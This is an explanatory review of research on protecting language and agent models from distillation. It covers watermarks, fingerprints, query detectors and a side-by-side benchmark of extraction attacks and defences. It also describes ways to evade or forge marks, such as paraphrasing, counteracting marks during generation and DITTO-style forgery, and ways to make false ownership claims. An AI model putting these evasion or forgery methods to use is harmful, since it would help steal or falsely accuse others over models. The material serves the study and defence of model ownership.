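A provider that has traced the copying accounts and kept the answers it gave them is better placed to show that a model was copied, even if it doesn't know exactly which answers the copier used. With 5 per cent of the training text marked and the weights available, the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶ even when only one in 1,000 of the provider's stored answers had been in the training data. Without the weights, the test required about 10,000 questions.

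The test is weaker when the tester guesses wrong about what kind of text the surrogate was trained on. For a surrogate trained on English text, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English but between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in other languages. The test also weakened when the mark's green set depended on the last four tokens instead of the last one. The p-value rose from about 10⁻⁴⁴ to 0.04 because the surrogate had seen each combination too rarely to learn it.

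### Marks designed for surrogates

Adding the same amount to every green token wastes some of the damage to the answer, since a surrogate is unlikely to adopt a word it finds implausible. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapted antidistillation sampling to this problem. Their method, ADFP, uses a small proxy model to estimate which words would do most to teach a surrogate the mark, and changes each token's logit in proportion to

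Δ(t) = q(t) × (1 − L) if t is green, and −q(t) × L if it isn't.

Here q(t) is the proxy's probability for token t, and L is the total probability it gives to green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives probabilities of 0.6 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to C, and A and C are green. Then L is 0.7, and the changes for A, B and C are 0.18, −0.21 and 0.03. The usual method would raise A and C equally, while ADFP raises A six times as much as C.

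On school mathematics, when both methods left the teacher equally accurate, ADFP lowered the surrogate's p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. A p-value of 0.01 is still weak evidence for an accusation, although ADFP calculates it cautiously, so the true evidence may be somewhat stronger. Stronger marks reduce the teacher's accuracy more. In a test that mixed marked and unmarked training data, the teacher solved only 52 per cent of the problems with ADFP and 47 per cent with the ordinary mark. Both marks became harder to detect as the share of marked data fell, though ADFP kept its advantage except at very low shares.

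An older method hides a wave in the probabilities instead of favouring a different set of words each time. Zhao, Wang and Li (2023), in *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking*, called it GINSEW. It divides the vocabulary into two fixed groups and uses a secret key to turn each input into a number g between 0 and 1. If the first group's total probability is Q, GINSEW changes it to

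[Q + ε(1 + cos(fg))] ÷ (1 + 2ε),

where f is a secret frequency and ε sets the strength. With Q = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the first group's probability swings between 36 and 64 per cent as g changes. The owner then plots the suspect's probabilities against g and checks for a wave with frequency f.

For each of two translation tasks and one story-writing task, the researchers trained 20 surrogates on marked outputs and 30 independent models without them. GINSEW ranked every surrogate above every independent model. With only 30 independent models per task, though, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 10 per cent. When the researchers replaced words with random synonyms, GINSEW's ranking score fell from 100 to between 87 and 93. The scores of two older methods, which marked text by choosing particular synonyms, fell to between 60 and 69.

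GINSEW needs more marked data than the later tests. It detected copying reliably only when about half of the training data carried the mark. Its main test also requires that a third party, such as a court, can inspect the suspect model's probabilities. In one translation test, the wave was still visible from the suspect model's text alone, but it was much weaker.

### Testing for copied weights with altered photographs

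An owner who has released a model's weights can study them in advance to find inputs that get an unusual response. *SIF* (Zhao, Lou and Zheng, 2026) does this with 200 ordinary photographs, each paired with a request such as to describe the image. It changes each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, until the model's answer contains far more words than usual from a "green" list that only the owner knows. The answer still describes the picture sensibly, and the model itself is unchanged.

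The researchers treated two open models with 7 billion parameters as stolen. They stored the weights at lower precision, trained the models further on four sets of images and questions, and tested versions that others had trained and published. The table gives the percentage of altered photographs that still produced a recognisable answer, alongside the best result from seven earlier methods.

| Change to the stolen model | LLaVA-1.5, SIF | LLaVA-1.5, best earlier | Qwen2.5-VL, SIF | Qwen2.5-VL, best earlier |
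|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 89 | 79 | 98 | 95 |
| 4-bit weights | 49 | 43 | 88 | 78 |
| Two published versions | 31–37 | 11–16 | 72–89 | 14–79 |
| Further training on four datasets | 49–67 | 25–49 | 43–71 | 24–61 |

GUI-Actor, one of the published Qwen versions, is a model for operating graphical interfaces. SIF matched it on 72 per cent of photographs, and no earlier method matched it on more than 14 per cent.

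Even the lowest rate, 31 per cent, would be strong evidence if unrelated models almost never match. An unrelated model that matched 1 per cent of the time would produce about two matches in 200, compared with 62 at the lowest rate. The researchers found no matches on four unrelated models for each target, including smaller or larger models from the same family. But they had set each photograph's threshold high enough that no unrelated model in their calibration set would pass it. If the final test used the same unrelated models, none of them could have matched.

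A thief can try to recognise the test questions and answer them with a different model. SIF's photographs got past such a filter about 85 per cent of the time, compared with at most 11 per cent for three earlier methods, which use odd questions or produce irrelevant answers. Ordinary image processing is a bigger problem. Saving the photographs as JPEG files cut the match rate on LLaVA to 18 per cent, and resizing them, as many agents do, cut it to 23 per cent. SIF also needs a fairly long written answer (its tests excluded cases with fewer than 80 tokens), so it would not work on an agent that returns only clicks.

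Text-only tests avoid the image problem. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) added text to multiple-choice questions until the protected model switched to an answer it had given a low probability. Modified copies tend to make the same switch. The test's average AUROC was 0.986 across four model families, with perfect scores on three.

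### Tests on 154 multimodal models

Shared components can make independent multimodal models look alike. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same language model, and their similarity score under the HuRef fingerprinting method was 0.97. Huang and colleagues therefore built a fingerprint, AttnPrint, from how a model connects text with images, but using it requires access to the suspect model's internals.

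AttnPrint gives the model an image and some text and records the attention weights, which show how strongly the model links each text token to each patch of the image. It treats these weights as a signal and keeps only the lowest fifth of the frequencies, since fine-tuning and compression mostly disturb the higher ones. It then measures the strength of what remains in each layer as a single number. If two models' numbers rise and fall together from layer to layer, one model probably came from the other. AttnPrint gave the Qwen and InternVL pair a similarity score of 0.65, and gave four other pairs with related language models scores between 0.22 and 0.52.

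The researchers tested 154 models from 19 architectures, including 64 distilled ones. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, AttnPrint recognised 96 per cent of modified copies overall, compared with 86 per cent for HuRef. AttnPrint recognised 95 per cent of fully fine-tuned copies, 94 per cent of pruned ones (copies with some weights or layers removed), and all copies that were lightly fine-tuned, compressed or merged with other models.

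For distilled models, Huang and colleagues devised a separate test, DistillTrace, which needs no mark. The owner sends the suspect model 200 questions with images, then uses the original model to calculate the probability of each answer, along with the probabilities of answers from four unrelated models. If the original consistently assigns higher probabilities to the suspect's answers than to the others, the suspect may have been distilled from it. The unrelated models serve as a baseline because any competent model gives predictable answers to easy questions.

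The 64 surrogates came from four teachers, four smaller students and four datasets, which covered geometry, picture descriptions, arithmetic with tables, and screenshots of web pages. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, DistillTrace caught 21 of them (33 per cent). The detection rate fell to between 10 and 19 per cent when the suspect used a system prompt, different sampling settings or retrieved documents, as most commercial products do. A negative result is therefore very weak evidence that a model was not copied. The test costs only about $0.57 for 200 questions, but the questions have to resemble those the copier used.

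### A fingerprint in ordinary answers

Many fingerprints consist of a few secret questions with prearranged answers, and further training or a changed system prompt can easily disrupt them. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead spreads the evidence over many normal answers. Its method, PROSE, trains the model before release to end its answers on one subject with sentences that follow certain patterns of meaning. In mathematics, a pattern might relate a calculation to its result in a particular way. The words and numbers vary, but the relations between them stay the same.

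To check a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 ordinary questions on the subject and has a language model judge whether each conclusion fits one of the secret patterns. The researchers estimate that an unmarked model's conclusions fit by accident at most 2.95 per cent of the time, or about three times in 100 questions. They set the threshold at 22 matches, which keeps the calculated chance of wrongly flagging a model as a copy below one in 1,000.

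PROSE detected the fingerprint in all 57 tests, which covered three text models under 19 conditions, including compression, pruning and translating the answers into another language and back. It flagged none of the three models without the fingerprint, though three are too few to measure a false-positive rate. The fingerprint also survived further training on each of four datasets.

Distillation also passed on the fingerprint. Sun and colleagues trained a surrogate on 1,000 of the marked model's answers, only 50 of them about mathematics, and 57 of the surrogate's 100 test answers matched. Five other methods failed regardless of how many answers were about mathematics. This makes PROSE more sensitive, but it also means that a positive result does not show whether the suspect's developer copied the weights or only the outputs. To find out, an owner would need a further test such as AttnPrint.

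### False claims of ownership

Most of this research assumes an honest owner and a dishonest suspect. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined how a dishonest owner could accuse an honest suspect. Inputs altered to get a strange answer from one model often get the same answer from others. A dishonest accuser can look for inputs that work on many models, register them as a fingerprint of their own model, and then claim to find that fingerprint in a competitor's product. The attack always succeeded against the common type of scheme they studied, and it worked on Amazon's Rekognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) repeated the attack on three fingerprinting methods and found that independent models appeared about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer. As a remedy, it proposes fingerprints aimed at a specified target.

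Word-choice marks have a similar weakness if the accuser can choose the key after the suspect model exists. Someone who tries 1,000 random keys on an innocent model should expect one of them to give a p-value below 0.001. Fixing the key beforehand prevents this. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes this step in its fingerprint, which stores an owner's name in a model's answers to 192 two-choice questions. An accuser who could decide afterwards which answers count as 0 and which as 1 could read any name into any model. Before releasing the model, the owner therefore registers the name and a secret seed with a trusted timestamping service. The seed determines the questions and how their answers are coded.

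A timestamp does not stop an accuser from registering inputs that they already know will work on many models, so a neutral party must test the inputs on independent models that the accuser didn't choose. SIF's altered photographs and the altered multiple-choice questions both need this check, because their makers search for inputs with unusual effects, just as a dishonest accuser would.

### Forged and accidental marks

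A third party can also imitate an owner's mark. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on a target's marked text and compared its logits before and after training. Averaging the differences over many contexts cancels most of what the model learned about particular subjects and leaves an estimate of the mark. The forger then adds this estimate to the logits of any compatible model.

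When a 3-billion-parameter model imitated an 8-billion-parameter one, the detector accepted 70 per cent of the smaller model's forged book reports and 75 per cent of the larger model's real ones, at a nominal false-positive rate of 1 per cent. But at that setting the detector also flagged 9 per cent of the smaller model's unmarked book reports, so its real false-positive rate was much higher than 1 per cent. For creative writing, the paper gives the forgery rate as 93 per cent in one table and 76 per cent in another.

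The forgers also imitated SynthID, Google DeepMind's mark, which alters how the model samples words instead of favouring words on a list. The detector accepted 84 to 89 per cent of forgeries in creative writing, but 13 and 6 per cent in book reports, about the same as for unmarked text. Despite the book report results, the paper presents the SynthID forgeries as evidence that the attack works on marks in general.

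A test for copying could wrongly implicate an innocent developer who trained on forged text, or on a provider's real answers picked up from the public web. A mark shows that the suspect trained on marked text, but the provider needs other evidence, such as account records, to show who collected that text and how.

### Later training and rewriting

A copier can also try to remove the mark by training the copy further. Sander and colleagues trained a surrogate on data that was 10 per cent marked, then trained it again on conversations written by people. The second round of training weakened the mark considerably, raising the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, but the mark was still easily detectable. Reinforcement learning, which undid much of the effect of antidistillation sampling, could affect a mark differently.

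Rewriting the answers before training on them is probably a greater threat, because it changes the sequences of words that carry the mark. An and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which paraphrasing, or counteracting the mark while the surrogate generates text, largely erased it. A mark based on meaning, such as the one in PROSE, should survive rewriting better. PROSE's mark survived translation of the finished answers, but a copier who knows the patterns could rewrite the conclusions.

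### Marks in an agent's actions

Much of an agent's output is too short to carry a watermark based on word choice. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most of the signal disappears when a decision becomes a brief tool call, such as sending an email. Text from websites and tools also dilutes the signal, because the provider's model didn't write it.

Several designs from 2026 mark the agent's decisions instead. AGENTWM finds different sequences of tool calls that achieve the same result and makes the agent favour some of them. *AgentMark* (2026) puts an identifier into the agent's planning choices without changing how often it makes each choice overall. ActHook, described in *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), protects collections of execution traces that others might train on. It adds a harmless extra step to some traces, such as checking that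 a new file exists, and puts a secret phrase in the requests for those traces. If a suspect agent takes the extra step much more often when the phrase is present, its developer probably trained it on those traces. *LoRo-Mark* (2026) lists a method that marks an agent's stored memory, so the owner can test it without a record of the steps.

A screen agent could apply the same principle by using a secret key to decide whether to favour a menu or an equally good keyboard shortcut. Each choice carries at most one bit of information, so the test would need many of them. If a surrogate picked the favoured route 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, an owner would need about 400 choices for the result to be four standard deviations above chance.

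These methods work only if the surrogate inherits the preference. *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (2026) argues that small shifts in an agent's probabilities that change from step to step resemble random noise and are lost during distillation. It proposes placing the watermark in the choice between several nearly equivalent agents that could handle the same subtask.

Action marks can also be forged. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) simulated an attacker who studies 200 marked traces from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and rewrites 50 unmarked traces to imitate them. The detector accepted 17 of the 50 forgeries when the key depended on the step number and recent actions, as in AgentMark, and 9 when the key depended only on the preceding actions. The detector accepted 41 when the key depended on the meaning of the current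 situation, probably because the same situations recur and the attacker can learn the preferred action for each. The paper proposes including a different identifier in the key for each session, so that preferences learned from old traces no longer apply. But a surrogate also learns from old traces, so changing the key every session could keep it from inheriting the mark.

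## How the defences performed in a side-by-side test

Most test results for these defences and marks come from their inventors, who each chose their own models, data and attackers. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a text-only benchmark that tested ten defences, six extraction attacks and two ways of rewriting protected answers under the same procedure.

In the attack comparison, the target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and every surrogate started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the defence comparison, the target was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the surrogates started as Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. About 80 per cent of the shared requests were prompts that people had typed into chatbots, and the rest came from public question sets. The standard number of requests was 1,000, and four of the attacks also ran with 100 and 10,000. The benchmark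 tested each defence against only two or three of the attacks, covering 27 of the 60 possible pairings.

### Six attacks compared

SeqKD trains the surrogate directly on the target's full answers. Model Leeching puts its requests into templates and keeps only the answer from each reply. QEDKS starts with three questions and generates the rest from templates and the target's earlier answers. The other three attacks also use the surrogate's own answers. LoRD and SODA compare them with the target's, while GAD trains a second model to distinguish the two and uses that model's output to train the surrogate.

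Accuracy in the table is the average score on six tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. Fidelity is scored on replies to 3,000 open-ended prompts. A perfect match scores 1 and unrelated texts score about 0. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in a reply that repeat an earlier one.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) | Fidelity | Repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 61.10 | 0.337 | 12 |
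| Model Leeching | 61.05 | 0.073 | 6 |
| LoRD | 57.41 | 0.289 | 19 |
| SODA | 61.12 | 0.338 | 12 |
| GAD | 55.80 | 0.148 | 56 |
| QEDKS | 59.10 | 0.349 | 12 |

SeqKD and Model Leeching have almost the same average capability but very different fidelity. Their scores also differ by subject. Model Leeching scored higher than SeqKD on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (63 against 59 per cent), and lower on school mathematics (77 against 85 per cent). GAD had the best mathematics score, 86 per cent, but scored only 35 per cent on MMLU.

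### The missing starting score

The benchmark doesn't include the surrogate's scores from before the attack. In *Llamba*, a paper on a different kind of language model, Bick, Katsch and colleagues (2025) tested the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four of the six tests.

| Test | Before any attack (%) | After SeqKD (%) | After Model Leeching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 55.1 | 51.9 | 56.0 |
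| HellaSwag | 79.3 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| MMLU | 68.0 | 58.6 | 63.4 |
| WinoGrande | 73.9 | 67.3 | 65.4 |

The six attacks produced 24 scores on these tests, and 23 of them are below the untrained model's. There is no sign that the attacks helped, but the gap doesn't prove that they did harm, because some of it may come from differences in how the two teams worded the questions.

The results at other budgets support the same conclusion. With 100 requests, SeqKD updates the surrogate's weights only about three times, so the surrogate is nearly unchanged.

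| Attack | Accuracy at 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 requests (%) | Fidelity at 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7 / 61.1 / 60.5 | 0.343 / 0.337 / 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.9 / 61.1 / 61.4 | 0.344 / 0.338 / 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7 / 61.1 / 56.3 | 0.337 / 0.073 / −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9 / 59.1 / 57.7 | 0.350 / 0.349 / 0.350 |

Sending a hundred times as many requests made almost no difference to SeqKD's accuracy. The surrogate probably had nearly all of its 61 per cent accuracy from the start, so the benchmark doesn't show that extraction transferred any capability.

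The same applies to fidelity. All four surrogates scored about 0.34 after 100 requests, presumably because the two Llama models already write alike. Capability and fidelity diverged in this experiment only because training with Model Leeching made its surrogate lose this initial resemblance.

SeqKD and SODA also lost fidelity at 10,000 requests, where more than 40 per cent of the four-word sequences in their surrogates' replies were repeats. Training on ten times as many of the target's answers should make a surrogate more like the target, so the loss more likely came from a fault in the training than from a limit on how closely a surrogate can imitate the target. A real copier would notice the repetition and train the surrogate again.

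### Altered answers

Three of the defences alter answers to make them worse training data: antidistillation sampling, DOGe and trace rewriting. Liu and colleagues tested each against SeqKD, SODA and QEDKS. In eight of the nine pairings, the surrogate's accuracy changed by at most 1.1 percentage points, and sometimes rose. The exception was antidistillation sampling against QEDKS, which lowered accuracy from 63.3 to 59.8 per cent and fidelity from 0.142 to −0.074.

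Liu and colleagues suggest that each attack uses the altered answers differently. SODA, for example, only trains the surrogate to prefer them to its own. The training settings may also explain the results. QEDKS used a learning rate ten times as high as SeqKD's and updated the weights about 125 times instead of 31. A surrogate that learns more from the altered answers will also be damaged more by them. SeqKD's surrogate had little fidelity for a defence to remove, since it scored −0.019 even without one.

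These small effects are consistent with the much larger ones that the defences' inventors reported, because the inventors tested mathematics. Only about 6 per cent of the benchmark's requests were mathematics problems, and five of its six tests are multiple choice. If a defence lowered the mathematics score by 20 points and left the others unchanged, the average would fall by 3.3 points. The paper gives only average scores for the defences, so it doesn't show how they affected mathematics.

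Chance may also have affected the results, because the benchmark reports only one run for each condition. According to its description, SeqKD ran twice on the same Llama models with 1,000 requests and no defence, and the two surrogates scored 61.1 and 58.3 per cent. Most of the measured effects of the defences are smaller than this 2.8-point difference.

### What customers lose

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) measured how much altered answers would hurt customers, which the benchmark doesn't do. It tested nine simpler defences, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. The student trained on 10,000 answers about mathematics, programming and general requests. The table shows the strongest version of each defence. The teacher's column gives the accuracy of the answers that customers would receive.

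| Change to the answers | Student, mathematics (%) | Student, programming (%) | Teacher, mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72 |
| 30% replaced with wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60 |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 13 |

Most of these changes hurt the customer more than the copier. Wrong answers lowered mathematics scores by 18 points for customers and by about one point for the student, although they also lowered the student's conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. The gains in programming are probably due to chance, since the difference between 91.5 and 93.9 per cent is only four problems out of 164.

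The teacher's score casts doubt on the result for removing the reasoning, which looks like the one strong defence. Deleting the working from a correct solution should leave the final answer correct, so the teacher's accuracy should have stayed near 78 per cent. It fell to 13 per cent, which suggests that the procedure also deleted or garbled most of the final answers. The student may have done badly because it trained on broken answers rather than because it had no reasoning to learn from. Jiang also says this student ended up worse than it started, but gives no starting score.

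The two studies agree that altering answers rarely has much effect on a surrogate's average performance. Neither tests an attacker who responds to the defence. Libon and colleagues tried some simple responses to antidistillation sampling on school mathematics problems, with the defence set at five strengths. Deleting repeated passages from the answers recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. When the attacker could send twice as many queries as there were problems, and so ask again after a wrong answer, the student recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at the three lowest strengths. When the interface also let the attacker set the first word of each answer, larger query budgets brought nearly full recovery at all five strengths. Neither of the two studies goes on to train the surrogate with reinforcement learning, which Javaheri and colleagues found undoes much of this defence.

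### Request detectors

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on batches of 50 requests: MMD, PRADA and SEAT, which looks for unusual similarity between requests.

| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged (%) | QEDKS batches flagged (%) | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 | 100 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 5 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| SEAT | 5 | 100 | 0 of 4 |

QEDKS was easy to detect because templates and follow-up questions produce unusually uniform requests. SeqKD mostly sent prompts that real people had written, so its requests were hard to detect. Requests would also be hard to detect if a copier replayed its own users' conversations, as Anthropic says Xiaomi did.

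In the MMD detector's original test, Liu and colleagues used batches of 1,500 requests and attacks that relied mostly on templates or encyclopedia text. Larger batches might reveal a little more about SeqKD. The benchmark's false alarm rates are nearly meaningless because it used only four honest batches. A detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true false alarm rate of about 50 per cent.

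### Marks and lineage tests

None of the three provenance marks reliably passed to a surrogate. ADFP gave no evidence against SeqKD or SODA, and its p-value for QEDKS was 0.88. GINSEW's scores in the benchmark were all between 10⁻²³ and 10⁻¹⁹, so they are probably rounding errors. Its score for QEDKS rose 24-fold when the answers carried the mark, which Liu and colleagues call its clearest separation, but the unmarked SODA surrogate scored higher than the marked QEDKS one.

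The third mark, the word-choice mark that Sander and colleagues studied, led to a false accusation. The QEDKS surrogate trained on unmarked answers got a p-value of 2.6 × 10⁻⁸, about the same as the one trained on marked answers. A provider who tested only the suspect would have taken this as near-certain proof of copying, which is a problem at any scale. The mark also failed to detect SeqKD and SODA, but this is little evidence of how it would perform against larger campaigns. The benchmark used only 1,000 marked answers, compared with 100,000 in Sander and colleagues' work, and a form of the mark that is hard to inherit because its word lists depend on the last four tokens.

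DuFFin, the tenth defence, tests whether a suspect model was derived from the target by asking it 508 multiple-choice questions and counting how often their answers match. The three surrogates matched the target on 25, 25 and 47 per cent of questions, while four models that had not copied it matched on 28, 36, 55 and 71 per cent. The AUROC was 0.167, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Good models agree with one another because they are often right, so the score partly measures ability. The highest-scoring model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is a poor example of an unrelated model because it comes from the same family as the target, but excluding it would raise the AUROC to only 0.22.

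### What rewriting cost the surrogate

Liu and colleagues also rewrote marked answers before training a SeqKD surrogate on them. They used the paraphrasing model DIPPER and a translation model that turned each answer into French and back.

| Mark | Accuracy (%): not rewritten / paraphrased / translated | Fidelity: not rewritten / paraphrased / translated |
|---|---|---|
| ADFP | 60.3 / 56.7 / 48.9 | 0.325 / 0.140 / 0.035 |
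| GINSEW | 56.3 / 56.2 / 51.1 | 0.376 / 0.167 / 0.047 |
| Word-choice mark | 58.1 / 56.1 / 48.6 | 0.377 / 0.173 / 0.088 |

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by up to 3.6 points and reduced fidelity by more than half. Translation lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points and removed most of the fidelity. The experiment can't show whether rewriting removes a mark, because the surrogates had not inherited one. The word-choice test gave no evidence of copying even without rewriting (p = 0.31), and its p-value rose to 0.53 with paraphrasing and 0.80 with translation.

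*DistillGuard* seems to conflict with these results, because its students lost little or nothing when the provider paraphrased the answers. The rewriting tools probably explain the difference. Jiang told a general language model to keep each answer correct when paraphrasing, and an attacker could do the same. An attacker may not need to rewrite the answers at all. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) counteracted the inherited watermarks while the surrogate generated text. This removed the watermarks, and the surrogate kept what it had learned.

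### From 10,000 requests to millions

Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, about 15,000 times the benchmark's largest budget. The benchmark's defence tests used only 1,000 requests, and its targets were open models from 2024 with surrogates from the same families. A company that collects millions of answers from a much stronger model has more to gain, and its surrogate has more chances to inherit a mark. Results from 1,000 requests can't predict either effect at that scale. The benchmark's more durable findings are that a defence can work against one attack and fail against another, and that a detector needs testing on models that copied nothing.

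### What a test of multimodal agents would have to measure

A test of screen agents would need scores for both the untrained surrogate and the target. Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison for skills by dividing the gain from a released trace by the gain from the original skill, so 0 means the trace didn't help and 100 per cent means it helped as much as the skill. The equivalent for a surrogate is (trained − untrained) ÷ (target − untrained).

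*OS-Wizard* (2026) trains agents on recorded work in specialised software. This training raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, from 39.1 to 42.9 per cent. But agents' scores vary from run to run. In *SoftwareGym* (2026), one model scored 72.6, 70.1 and 68.5 per cent on the same 244 OSWorld tasks, a wider spread than *OS-Wizard*'s gain. A side-by-side test would therefore need several runs of each condition.

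A side-by-side test would also need several environments. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B has a reported score of 52.3 per cent on OSWorld but completed only 5.7 per cent of the tasks in *OpenComputer* (2026). A surrogate could likewise match its target on familiar programs but fail on others. Running the surrogate and its target in the same harness would help avoid mistaking differences in software for differences in ability.

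A further control would train the same surrogate on another model's successful runs. On a test of scientific software, an 8-billion-parameter *OS-Wizard* model scored 46.6 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model that had supplied its training data, scored 42.6 per cent. A model that outscores the models it learned from may have gained much of its skill from practising the right tasks, regardless of which model demonstrated them.

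To measure fidelity, testers could show the target and the surrogate the same screen and check whether they choose the same button, including on screens where the target chooses wrongly. Comparing the exact pixels they click would penalise harmless differences. Testers should also repeat the test with the screenshots hidden or swapped, because a surrogate that does equally well without the correct screenshots has not learned to read the screen.

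Query budgets need to include failed attempts. *Gym-Anything* (2026) trained a small agent on about 2,000 successful runs by a stronger agent, which made up to four attempts at each of 10,000 tasks. That could be up to 40,000 attempts, or 800,000 requests at 20 per attempt. A detector would receive all of those requests, while the surrogate is trained on only a small share of them.

For each defence, the test should measure how many tasks customers can still complete, how long they wait, and whether they can still find an agent's mistakes. Checking only the final answers isn't enough, since *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* shows that a defended model's explanations can get worse while its final answers stay correct. The test should also let attackers clean the data, repeat failed tasks and continue training with reinforcement learning.

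Tests of marks and detectors need to include realistic innocent models. Xu and colleagues also marked their traces with harmless extra actions. The simplest marks appeared in 94 to 100 per cent of runs by agents trained on those traces, and in at most 1.9 per cent of runs by the untrained model. Marks that depended on an earlier tool result or error appeared in only 16 to 32 per cent of the trained agents' runs. But the untrained model is an easy comparison, and the false accusation in Liu and colleagues' benchmark involved a surrogate trained on unmarked answers. A test for agents should therefore include surrogates trained on unmarked recordings of the same tasks.
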